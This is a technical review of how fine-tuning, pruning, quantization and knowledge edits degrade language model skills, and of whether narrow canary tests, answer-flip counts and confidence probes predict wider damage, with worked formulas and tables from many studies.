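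Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, software tool use or American bar exam questions, and measured nine older abilities before and after. The settings with the best chemistry score raised it by 36.8 points and lowered the average of the older abilities by 8.5. Gentler settings raised the chemistry score by 34.6 points and lowered that average by only 1.4. The last 2.2 points of chemistry improvement therefore came with 7.1 of the 8.5 points lost on older abilities. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

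The bar exam was an exception. The fine-tuning settings with the best balance gained 23.3 points on the exam but lost 9.9 elsewhere. When the researchers allowed a loss of no more than two points, the gain shrank to 7.3. With a permitted loss of three points, ordinary fine-tuning still gained only 7.3, while a method in which the model learns from its own attempts, guided by a copy that has seen the correct answer, gained 18.5.

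Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, that smaller learning rates greatly reduced the damage and kept performance on the new task comparable. But these didn't always prevent the damage entirely, and neither did the other remedies they tried, including LoRA, averaging the old and new weights, and giving less weight to the tokens that were hardest for the model to learn.

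CapTrack provides the clearest evidence that a low learning rate isn't always enough to prevent damage. Thede and colleagues used a rate of 0.000001 for instruction tuning, one fiftieth of the rate in the 2025 safety tax experiments, and still found large losses in languages and habits. Their training data was much larger, so the many small steps could have added up. When they varied the rate for a Llama model trained with LoRA, higher rates consistently improved its legal performance but made it lose more of its other abilities.

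Learning rates may also explain part of the safety tax. Huang and colleagues trained all their models at a rate of 0.00005, and Xie and colleagues used the same rate whenever they updated all the weights. The QLoRA run without a tax used one fifth of that rate, but it also changed only a small set of added weights, so we can't tell whether the lower rate made the difference. Rewriting the examples helped without a change in learning rate, so the wording of the data matters too.

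These differences in settings may explain why reports of forgetting vary so widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning lowered general abilities, such as following instructions and understanding other languages, by an average of 33.2 points. A developer who uses gentler settings than the paper's may see a small fraction of that drop.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that wouldn't require testing old skills. They tracked how far the weights had moved, by several measures, and how well the model was learning the new task. Neither distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the harmless ones, so a developer would still need to test the old skills directly.

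Most losses in these experiments appeared on tests that require a written response, including IFEval, programming, mathematics and refusing harmful prompts. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag stayed fairly stable. The students that learned from another model's chat answers also kept their MMLU scores and did worse on written mathematics, but they mostly kept their IFEval scores. Instruction following is therefore not a dependable canary for fine-tuning, because some training damages mathematics but leaves instruction following mostly intact.

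### Counting the answers lost and gained

Lost and gained answers can cancel out in an average score after fine-tuning, as they can after quantization. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question. They counted an answer as lost if it was right before training and wrong afterwards, and as gained if the reverse was true.

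Lucky guesses inflate both counts on multiple-choice tests. A model may guess correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards without having forgotten anything. If a question has k options and the model guesses evenly when it doesn't know the answer, there is one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers. The share of questions that should switch from right to wrong by luck alone is then

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

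Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test both before and after fine-tuning. The 40% of answers it got wrong before fine-tuning imply that another 13.3% were lucky guesses. Multiplying 13.3% by the 40% it gets wrong afterwards gives 5.3%, the share of questions expected to switch from right to wrong by luck. If 12% actually switched, luck doesn't explain the forgetting on about 6.7% of the questions, even though the average score didn't change.

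Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and clear gains in mathematics. Training base models (those without chat training) to reason at length caused similar forgetting and larger gains in mathematics and logic. Scores on a math canary would have risen in these cases while the models lost some factual knowledge.

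The correction can overestimate or underestimate how many switches come from luck. It can overestimate them if a model that doesn't know the answer tends to make the same guess both times. It can underestimate them because the researchers sampled the answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would sometimes lose an answer that it only partly knew. Running the original model twice would show how many switches come from sampling alone.

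A model can also appear to lose an answer because its way of responding has changed. Harmon and colleagues describe models trained on computer code that answered a question about American presidents and then wrote code, which made the final answer hard to identify. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The models had kept knowledge that a plain prompt no longer brought out reliably.

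### What a recovery test can show

In a recovery test, researchers retrain the altered model a little or change its prompt to see whether the failed skill comes back. The test is most convincing when the retraining data contains no examples of the skill. If a few dozen ordinary chat answers restore a model's olympiad scores, the ability to solve the problems must have survived, because the chat answers couldn't have taught it. If the data consists of worked math problems, the model may have learned the math again.

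Retraining the original model in the same way helps separate these possibilities. In an invented example, fine-tuning lowers a model's score from 80% to 50%, and a short retraining raises it to 74%. If the same retraining raises the original model from 80% to 86%, some of the altered model's 24-point gain probably comes from new learning rather than recovery, and it still scores 12 points below the retrained original.

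A retrained model can also score better without recovering the whole skill. Xie and colleagues found that training on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the safety average of s1.1-7B from 38.3% to 89.3%. They concluded that the model could already identify harmful requests and that the examples only activated this ability. But the model also began to refuse nearly half of the harmless prompts in XSTest, all of which it had answered before. The examples may have taught it to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. A recovery test for safety should therefore include harmless requests, just as one for arithmetic should use new sums.

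A skill that seems lost after a failed recovery test may only need a different remedy. In the experiments with another model's chat answers, reinforcement learning on olympiad problems didn't consistently restore performance, but training on the student's own earlier answers usually did. There is stronger evidence that a skill is really lost when several different remedies fail, including extensive ones, as happened with one-digit arithmetic in some models after layer pruning.

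Changing the form of the test takes less work than retraining the model. Joshi and colleagues suggest asking about the same ability in multiple-choice form. If the model can still pick the right answer but no longer writes it, at least part of the knowledge has survived. But this can't show that the model could still solve the problem without being shown the options.

If the skill can be recovered, the canary's warning was still correct, because users would have received the model with the failed skill. Recovery also means the developer may be able to repair the model with little effort. The repair is another intervention, so the developer has to rerun the canary and the broader tests after it.

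## Whether skills fail in a fixed order

A single canary could work for every intervention only if the same skill always failed first. Researchers who prune models have ranked skills by how early they fail, and their rankings contradict each other. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how they defined and scored the skills, but not all of it does.

### Rankings that conflict

Instruction following failed first when Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) removed whole attention heads and feed-forward neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*. They chose which parts to remove by estimating, on a small sample of text, how much the model's prediction error would change without each one. With 30% removed, the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, had fallen from 74% to 41%, and it had largely lost the ability to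 write JSON, a structured data format. Its accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell more slowly, and was still more than half the original with 50% removed.

*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025) reports the opposite for two small Llama-3.2 models. Removing feed-forward neurons lowered their MMLU and GSM8K scores but raised their IFEval scores, from 10.4% to 15.2% in the smaller model and from 9.4% to 13.1% in the larger. These were base models, so they had little instruction-following skill to lose. The result also depended on the rule for choosing neurons. Martra kept those with the widest range of incoming weights. Removing only 10% of neurons under any of three other rules severely damaged the smaller model's text prediction.

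Researchers disagree just as much about knowledge and reasoning. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) measured how many individual weights they could zero in models with up to 33 billion parameters before accuracy dropped by a twentieth. Fact recall failed first. They could zero 30% of the weights when the model answered trivia questions from memory, 50% when the prompt included a text with the answer, and 70% when that text contradicted what the model had learned. All these tests required a written answer that exactly matched the reference, so lucky guesses and differences in format do not explain the gap.

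A year later, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, found that scores on knowledge questions held up better than scores on other tasks. They removed deep layers from Llama-2-70B and briefly retrained it. The model's MMLU score stayed nearly flat until they had removed more than 40% of its layers, while its GSM8K and HellaSwag scores fell as soon as they removed any layers.

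Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, ranked reasoning as the most robust group of all. They pruned ten models in three ways and fitted the scores to a formula:

score after = score before × P × (1 − r)^α

Here r is the share of the model removed, α measures how quickly the score falls, and P corrects the fit at light pruning. For reasoning, α was 0.22 and P was 0.95. For question answering, α was 2.42 and P was 1.45. The formula predicts that removing half the model leaves 82% of its reasoning score and 27% of its question-answering score.

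### What the studies called reasoning

HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, shows how loosely researchers use the word "reasoning". Gromov and colleagues called it a reasoning test and found that performance on it failed early. Sengupta and colleagues also put it in their reasoning group, which was the most robust. Zhou and colleagues put it in their commonsense group, which held up best at three bits.

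All five tests in Sengupta and colleagues' reasoning group are multiple-choice, and none requires the model to write out steps. Their question-answering group has only one test, CoQA, in which the model writes answers to questions about a passage. The contrast between the two groups may therefore come mostly from format. In a further experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, α was 3.53 for CoQA but 0.52 for CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test in which the model chooses from five options.

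CoQA's collapse also seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that models can still answer from a supplied text after heavy pruning. One difference is that Jin and colleagues zeroed individual weights, while the pruning laws for each task combine that method with two cruder ones that merge layers or shrink the matrices.

Gromov and colleagues checked whether format explained their ranking by having the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. The score still stayed flat as they removed layers, so having to write doesn't always make a task fragile. Wang and Bagci accept this comparison in their audit of published rankings. But the intact model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning. That is 24% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and Wang and Bagci require 40% in their own experiments.

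### How guessing makes a skill look robust

Sengupta and colleagues didn't subtract the score expected from guessing, which averages 35% on the five reasoning tests used in their pruning laws. Llama-2-7B scored 64% on these tests before pruning. With 90% of the model removed, the formula predicts that it keeps 57% of that score, or about 37%. The model would seem to have kept more than half its reasoning ability even though it was barely better than guessing.

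The paper suggests removing 60% to 70% of a model for uses that rely heavily on reasoning. At 70%, the formula predicts that Llama-2-7B keeps 73% of its raw score but only about 40% of its above-chance performance. This is a rough estimate, because the formula describes an average over many models and pruning methods. The paper does note that scores approach chance on most tasks once 70% to 80% of the model is removed, and that its formula can't describe this floor.

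Salim and colleagues didn't correct for chance either. Eight of the nine tests in their knowledge and reasoning group have two or four options, and guessing on those eight would average about 31%. If the intact model averaged 65% on them, a damaged model could keep nearly half of that score by guessing. Chance also inflates the gap in retention between classification and written tasks in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. Wang and Bagci calculate that correcting for chance shrinks that gap from 27–40 points to 6–25.

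### The text that guides the pruning

The order of failure can change even when the pruning method stays the same. In a second experiment, Salim and colleagues used either book extracts or GSM8K training problems to choose which parts to remove. The unpruned model scored 72.3% on GSM8K, 54.5% on MMLU and ARC combined, and 76.4% on IFEval. The table shows the results as retention, with chance set at 25% for MMLU and ARC and at zero for GSM8K and IFEval.

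| Guiding text and share removed | GSM8K | MMLU and ARC | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, 10% | 26% | 86% | 92% |
| Books, 30% | 6% | 40% | 70% |
| Math problems, 10% | 98% | 88% | 93% |
| Math problems, 30% | 70% | 51% | 71% |

When books guided the pruning, mathematics failed first, and the GSM8K score fell to 18.7% with 10% of the model removed. When math problems guided it, multiple-choice scores fell the most. Instruction following didn't fail first in any of these four cases, although it did in the paper's main comparison, which left out GSM8K. The IFEval retention figure may be somewhat too high here, because broken text can satisfy some instructions by accident, such as a ban on commas.

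Reasoning models also seem to be sensitive to the guiding text. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) found that pruning hurts reasoning models more than it hurts typical language modelling. They think this is partly because standard methods are designed to preserve how a model processes input text, while most of a reasoning model's computation goes into generating its own text. Adding the model's own reasoning to the guiding text greatly improved the pruned models.

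### When broken answers look like lost mathematics

In one GSM8K problem, Quinn is 30, Jane is three years younger than Quinn, and Trent is five years older than Jane. Salim and colleagues' intact model correctly gave Trent's age as 32. After they removed half the model, it wrote a long sum of threes and fives, repeated it, and answered 9. The test counts this as a wrong answer, just as it would a slip in subtraction. The output doesn't show whether the model had forgotten how to do the calculation or could no longer write a coherent solution.

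Salim and colleagues counted these breakdowns by flagging text that was unusually easy to compress or that mostly repeated one three-word sequence. They flagged 27% of all GSM8K answers when half the model was removed. They conclude that much of the apparent loss of mathematical ability is a failure to respond coherently. However, they flagged only 30% of the wrong answers, so broken text explains a minority of the failures.

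A tester can separate format errors from content errors by asking the same question in several ways. Wang and Bagci asked damaged models to choose an answer from a list, write it plainly, put it in a JSON template, or write it twice, separated by a comma. At moderate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-it-twice format broke the template, and 79% of those outputs still contained the right answer. Models could plainly write the correct answer to 69% of the items they failed in this format. A sum in a strict template is therefore a poor test of addition unless the tester scores the template and the number separately.

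Reasoning models can also fail by never finishing their answers. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes pruned models that reach the correct answer but keep looping instead of giving it as final, and counts those responses as wrong. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports a pruned model that lost 14.0 points on AIME, 3.1 on MATH-500 and 1.9 on GSM8K. All three tests require written solutions, so the answer format doesn't explain why the score fell most on the hardest one. But the share of AIME solutions that hit the length limit also rose by 13.1 points, so many of the new failures may have been unfinished solutions.

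### Where a common order does appear

Wang and Bagci found a largely stable order once they compared short answers under controlled conditions. They applied seven kinds of damage to eight models, with 16 tasks in each of the four formats, and fitted the retention of each task to

retention = exp(−n × h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the task's fragility. Suppose one task has a fragility of 2 and another of 0.5. At a damage strength of 0.5 they retain 37% and 78%, and at a strength of 1 they retain 14% and 61%. More damage lowers both scores, but the fragile task always stays behind. Two kinds of damage therefore produce the same order if the tasks have similar relative fragilities under both.

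Four of the seven kinds of damage were random: adding noise, zeroing weights, silencing neurons and removing layers. Within a model, the median correlation between tasks' fragility under one kind of random damage and under another was 0.90. The other three kinds were Wanda, GPTQ and SparseGPT, which prunes weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Under these three, tasks mostly failed in the same order as under random damage to the same model, with a median correlation of 0.875.

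Three properties predicted which short answers failed first. Tasks were more fragile if the intact model preferred the right answer by only a narrow margin. Facts were more fragile if their answers were rare in a large collection of training text. Models also failed sooner when they had to write more. Compared with choosing from a list, fragility under compression was 1.4 times as high for plain answers, 2.1 times as high for JSON and 6.5 times as high for writing the answer twice.

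The second property may explain some of the disagreement about knowledge. Capitals of well-known countries were among the last things the models lost, while MMLU knowledge questions were more fragile than the average task. If fact recall is ranked as a single skill, its rank will therefore depend on which facts are tested.

The common order held across models for Wanda and SparseGPT, with median correlations of 0.92 and 0.93, but not for GPTQ, where the median was 0.10 across only six pairs of models. Removing a block of late layers also produced a different order from adding random noise, although only three models had enough usable tasks for the comparison. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the two orders was about zero. This fits the results of Gromov and colleagues, in which GSM8K scores fell early when they removed deep layers.

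The order was also unstable on tests that require longer answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models damaged by noise or Wanda pruning on GSM8K, programming, IFEval and function calling, in which a model writes commands for other software. Of the 16 combinations of task and model, 10 (63%) kept roughly the same rank under both kinds of damage, below the 75% they had required in advance. IFEval was always among the most robust quarter of tests, the opposite of its position in Salim and colleagues' main ranking.

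### The same threshold with different failures

Models can break at the same precision and still fail in different ways. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models on 67 weather-tool tasks, such as looking up a forecast or sending an alert. Most requests were in Polish, while the tools had English names. Bielik-Minitron-7B is a pruned and retrained relative of Bielik-11B, and Llama-PLLuM-8B comes from another family. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed at four of the six precisions tested. The bit counts are nominal.

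| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 80.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 44.8% | 50.7% | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 19.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.5% |

All three collapsed between three and two bits. Bielik-11B's dip at four bits was not statistically reliable after Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons.

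At two bits, Bielik-11B gave a final answer at the first step without using a tool in 37 of its 64 failures, nearly always with an invented temperature, forecast or alert. Eighteen of these answers followed the pattern of an example sentence about rain in Kraków in the instructions. The smaller Bielik model's failures typically ran to four steps and used about six times as many tokens. A canary that detects overlong responses could therefore work for the smaller model but miss most of the larger one's failures. At every precision, PLLuM usually wrote its tool calls in the right format but chose the wrong values or the wrong sequence of calls.

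Scoring rules nearly changed the main result. An early version of the test required exact figures such as 7.76, so a model could fail by rounding an intermediate step. With those scores, the collapse seemed to begin between four and three bits. After Prejzner changed the problems so that rounding didn't matter, the collapse began one step lower. Another rule rejected correct answers such as 46.4 because the model had returned a number where the test expected text.

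The shared threshold may not extend far beyond these models, which all specialise in Polish and have 7 to 11 billion parameters. Prejzner also didn't run general benchmarks, so the experiment can't show whether tool use fails before other skills.

### What fails first under each intervention

The table combines these rankings with results on quantization, knowledge edits and fine-tuning from earlier sections. Where researchers measured only one level of damage, it gives the largest loss.

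| Intervention | First or largest loss | Compared with | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing heads and neurons, main comparison | Instruction following | Mostly multiple-choice knowledge and reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Salim and colleagues |
| The same, guided by books | Written mathematics | MMLU, ARC, IFEval | Llama 3 Instruct | Salim and colleagues |
| The same, guided by math problems | MMLU and ARC | Written mathematics, IFEval | Llama 3 Instruct | Salim and colleagues |
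| Removing feed-forward neurons | MMLU and GSM8K | IFEval | Llama-3.2 base, 1 and 3 billion parameters | Martra |
| Zeroing individual weights | Fact recall | Answering from supplied text | OPT, LLaMA and Pythia | Jin and colleagues |
| Removing deep layers | GSM8K and HellaSwag | MMLU | Llama-2-70B | Gromov and colleagues |
| Three pruning methods combined | Written answers about a passage | Multiple-choice reasoning, not corrected for chance | Ten models, 1.3 to 30 billion parameters | Sengupta and colleagues |
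| Random damage, Wanda and SparseGPT | Short answers in strict templates | The same questions in simpler formats | Eight models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | Wang and Bagci |
| 3-bit quantization | Reasoning or knowledge, depending on model and method | Commonsense | Ten models, including Qwen3 and Llama-3 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Sequential ROME edits | No consistent first loss | MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B | Li and colleagues |
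| Instruction tuning on legal data | Multilingual ability | Knowledge, long texts | Llama, Gemma and Qwen | Thede and colleagues |

No skill fails first in every case, so a developer may have to choose a canary for each kind of intervention. "Pruning" is too broad a category, since the same method can badly damage mathematics or largely spare it, depending on the text used to guide it. The developer should also check the canary on each model family. Reusing a canary across families is best supported for short-answer tests under Wanda or SparseGPT, where different models lost skills in nearly the same order. For GPTQ and for tasks with long written answers, the order measured on one model is a poor predictor of the order on another.

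## Whether a failed canary predicts wider damage

Sensitivity is the share of damaged models on which the canary fails. A canary can have high sensitivity but low predictive value if it also fails on many healthy models.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a team alters 1,000 models and 100 of them, or 10%, suffer wider damage. The canary fails on 90% of the damaged models and on 20% of the healthy ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so only one alarm in three is right. In general,

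predictive value = s × d / (s × d + f × (1 − d))

where d is the share of models with damage, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate.

When damage is rare, fewer false alarms help much more than higher sensitivity. If the canary caught all 100 damaged models instead of 90, 36% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 90 but its false-alarm rate fell from 20% to 5%, 67% would be correct.

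A pass is more informative than a failure in this example. Only 10 of the 730 models that pass have damage, so a pass lowers the risk from 10% to 1.4%.

A second canary can also help. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, 81 damaged models and 36 healthy ones fail both canaries, so 69% of those models are damaged. But two canaries that require the same strict answer format would probably raise many of the same false alarms, so the second would add little.

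To estimate these rates for a real canary, researchers would have to measure both the canary and the wider damage on many altered models. Anand's study of knowledge edits measured both, but on only a few.

### A probe for trust in documents

Developers often connect a model to a search system that adds retrieved documents to the prompt. When a document contradicts the model's memory, the model should accept a genuine update and reject a false claim. Anand tested whether knowledge edits damage this judgment on unedited facts.

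For each question q, Anand chose two candidate answers: the one the unedited model remembers and a competing one. With a passage c in the prompt, the model's preference is

M = log P(competing answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

At M = 2, for example, the model assigns the competing answer about 7.4 times the probability of the remembered one. Each question came with four versions of the passage. One agreed with the remembered answer, one presented the competing answer as a genuine update, one stated it as a plain false claim, and one added an unsupported appeal to authority to the false claim.

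The 1,000 edits came from CounterFact and shared no subjects with the test questions. Anand kept the 174 of 500 candidate facts that the unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered confidently and correctly under three wordings of the prompt.

The average preference was a poor measure because large shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. The standard deviation was more informative. In a pilot with false claims, it fell from 12.08 to 5.56, so the model was treating different facts more alike.

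A narrower spread isn't necessarily harmful, so Anand also checked whether the model's strongest preferences were still its most reliable. Anand sorted the decisions from most to least confident and calculated the error rate as the model answered more of them. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better.

Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong. If the wrong one is its least confident, the error rates over its one, two, three and four most confident decisions are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.06. If the wrong one is its most confident, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases, but having the model abstain when it is unsure would prevent the error only in the first.

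| Version of Qwen | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.75% | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits, gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits, MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Severe random noise | 37.25% | 25.97 | 0.088 |

Editing with LoRA typically made the model harder to persuade and editing with MEMIT made it easier to persuade, but both made its confidence a less reliable guide to whether it was right. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

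### What the controls rule out

The matched noise changed the same layers by the same amount as the edits, so the size of the change doesn't explain the damage. Anand also tried noise at five strengths. Even the strongest, which severely lowered the MMLU score, raised the AURC less than either editor did, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the damage either.

Another control trained the model on scrambled edits, in which each fact received another fact's new answer. With a more aggressive LoRA setting, 100 scrambled edits narrowed the spread as much as 100 real ones, so Anand attributes that result to fine-tuning in general. The published results include no scrambled version of the gentle LoRA, so its damage may also come from fine-tuning in general, though the developer would have a worse model either way.

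The effect also appeared with edits from ZsRE and in Mistral-7B. But on Mistral, the rise in AURC varied from 0.047 to 0.149 depending on the order in which Anand applied the same 1,000 edits.

The gentle LoRA nearly tripled perplexity, so at least one check detected the damage. But perplexity was a poor measure of how much harm the edits did. MEMIT did almost the same harm as the gentle LoRA but raised perplexity by less than two points.

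The identical MMLU scores are also less impressive than they look. Scores change in steps of 0.25 percentage points, which is consistent with a 400-question test, and one dose of mild noise raised the score to 64.50%.

### The retrieval test

Anand then tested the models with a real search system. The document collection contained a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each fact, along with 600 irrelevant ones. The system searched once per question and gave every version of the model the same three documents. These were always the correct, outdated and misleading documents for that fact, so the test was harsher than ordinary use.

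The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.1% after the gentle LoRA edits and 45.4% after MEMIT. Across five checkpoints from two editors, the rise in AURC correctly ranked the models by retrieval accuracy.

Five checkpoints is a small sample, and simpler tests could have partly reproduced the ranking. MMLU and perplexity would both have put the unedited model first, MEMIT second and AlphaEdit, which scored only 2.9% on retrieval, last. The probe was useful on the gentle LoRA, where retrieval accuracy fell by 12.1 points while MMLU stayed the same. It couldn't distinguish between models with similar damage. AURC rose slightly more for the LoRA model than for the MEMIT model, but the LoRA model got about three more of the 174 questions right.

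The probe also didn't reliably identify which facts would fail. Anand measured how often a randomly chosen failure ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For LoRA, the probe scored 0.701, compared with 0.523 for the model's confidence before editing. For MEMIT, the probe scored only 0.513, below the 0.603 for confidence before editing.

This is evidence that a narrow test can predict a practical failure that MMLU misses. But the probe and the retrieval test use the same facts and the same kind of conflict, so the result doesn't show that the probe would predict a loss of arithmetic or programming ability.

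### Edited models that collapsed

Three of the five model-editor pairings Anand tested fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit reduced Qwen to 27.50%, MEMIT reduced Mistral to 24.25%, and the aggressive LoRA reduced Mistral to 21.25%. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked normal.

Anand used the editors' published settings, but estimated the typical keys for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which could have made both editors less stable. The AlphaEdit collapse also depended on the order and batch size of the edits, which a developer might consider harmless details. With the same edits in two other orders, Qwen scored 24.50% and 51.75%. It scored 57.50% with batches of 200 edits and 22.75% with batches of 50.

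Perplexity was too similar to distinguish one of the collapsed models from a model with intact exam scores. It was 30.70 for the AlphaEdit model, whose exam score was 27.50%, and 28.96 for the gentle LoRA model, whose exam score was 62.75%.

A canary would have much higher predictive value in a setting like this, because damage is so common. If 60% of edited models collapsed, 87% of the alarms from the canary in the example above, with its 20% false-alarm rate, would be correct. But a short run of MMLU would also catch these collapses, so the canary would have to be faster or use less compute to be worth running.

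### Answer flips and judged quality

Another possible warning sign is the number of benchmark answers that change, even if the score doesn't. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted answers that flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. The token flips discussed earlier include any change in the most likely next token. Six quantization schemes changed accuracy on seven tests by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

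Gains and losses nearly cancel because a model's confidence is lower on its wrong answers, so noise changes those more often. This offsets the fact that a random change should spoil a right answer more easily than it fixes a wrong one. On MMLU, a four-bit version of Llama-2-70B changed 5.0% of the answers that the original got right and 13.2% of those it got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At these rates, 30 right answers become wrong and about 53 wrong answers change. If a third of those 53 switch to the correct option, 18 become right. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

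To find out whether users would notice, Dutta and colleagues ran the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, and had GPT-4 score the responses out of ten. They found that more flips on MMLU went with lower scores in the larger models. These are the results for the original Llama-2-70B and five quantized versions (BnB is a popular quantization library):

| Version | Right MMLU answers changed | Wrong MMLU answers changed | MT-Bench |
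|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | – | – | 7.43 |
| BnB, 8 bits | 3.0% | 7.2% | 7.06 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 3.1% | 8.2% | 7.00 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 3.7% | 9.5% | 6.80 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 3.8% | 9.5% | 6.94 |
| BnB, 4 bits | 5.0% | 13.2% | 7.02 |

All the quantized versions scored below the original, but their scores were only loosely related to how many answers had changed. The four-bit BnB version changed the most answers and still scored higher than three of the others.

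The link did not hold in smaller models. SmoothQuant changed 9.3% of Llama-2-13B's right answers, yet the model's MT-Bench score rose from 6.52 to 6.86. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's judgments, but noise that large would also obscure the differences in the table. They describe flips only as a warning that the model's behaviour has changed, which may or may not harm a given task.

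### Which way the answers change

Some answers change even when nobody has altered the model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same benchmarks, and 1.3% of the answers flipped. With different serving software or hardware, up to 2.8% flipped. These flips come from tiny differences in rounding.

A flip rate also gives no direction. If q is the share of flips that go from right to wrong, then

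drop in accuracy = flip rate × (2q − 1)

When q is one half, accuracy stays the same however many answers flip, because gains and losses cancel. The table applies this formula to three of the models that Kübler and colleagues tested.

| Model and change | Flip rate | Flips for the worse | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, FP8 | 8.71% | 50% | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8-bit cache and attention | 9.03% | 54% | 0.79 points |
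| Llama-3.3-70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 4.18% | 57% | 0.61 points |

Dutta and colleagues called flip rates of 5% or more significant. Used as an alarm, that threshold would flag the FP8 model, which had lost no accuracy, and miss the 70-billion-parameter model, which had lost some. Kübler and colleagues instead test whether q is above one half, using a one-sided version of McNemar's test. Their test detected both real losses, each of which would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 tries.

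Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, found the same problem with KL divergence. They compared 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model and 41 of a coding model, Devstral. Across all versions, higher divergence correlated with lower benchmark scores (−0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the versions closest to the original models, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24.

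The researchers defined "closest" by a cutoff below which the correlation was no longer significant, so the correlation among those versions was bound to be weak. They therefore repeated the analysis with every version that kept at least 99% of the original score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. Those versions differ so little in quality that chance variation in the benchmarks could hide a real link. Among the versions below the first cutoff, divergence correlated with the number of flips (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral), but it mostly did not indicate whether the flips were improvements.

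A canary could have the same problem. If researchers validate it on a collection that includes badly damaged models, it may correlate strongly with wider damage and still be useless for choosing between two mildly compressed models, which is the choice developers usually face.

Changes that nearly cancel out in the total score can still matter to users. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models that make fixed-choice decisions, such as identifying what a customer wants. One four-bit version gave six fewer correct answers out of 31,275, but 436 of its decisions became worse and about 430 became better. A company that had built procedures around the old decisions might notice all of these changes.

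Most of these changes came from quantization. On a smaller set of 2,400 decisions, restarting the server, switching software or changing the batch size altered at most 0.92% of the results, while four-bit quantization altered 3.5% to 5.8%. Eight-bit quantization altered 0.9% to 2.1%, not always clearly more than a restart did.

Other researchers have confirmed that stable scores can hide flipped answers, but they haven't shown that flips predict worse responses. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) tested 120 combinations of model, benchmark and precision. In one, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points while 4.84% of answers flipped. They caution that their measures of divergence don't establish how users would perceive the quality. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes counting the questions that both the original and the altered model get right. If each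 model scores 60% but their correct answers overlap on only 55% of the questions, the altered model has lost 5% and gained a different 5%.

### When a few items can predict the rest

Damage to one skill can predict damage to many others if interventions tend to damage skills in the same proportions. Jin and Ren (2024) tested a version of this idea for fine-tuning in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They trained copies of OLMo, a family of open models, on 85 tasks and measured how much worse each copy became at predicting about 140,000 documents from the original training data.

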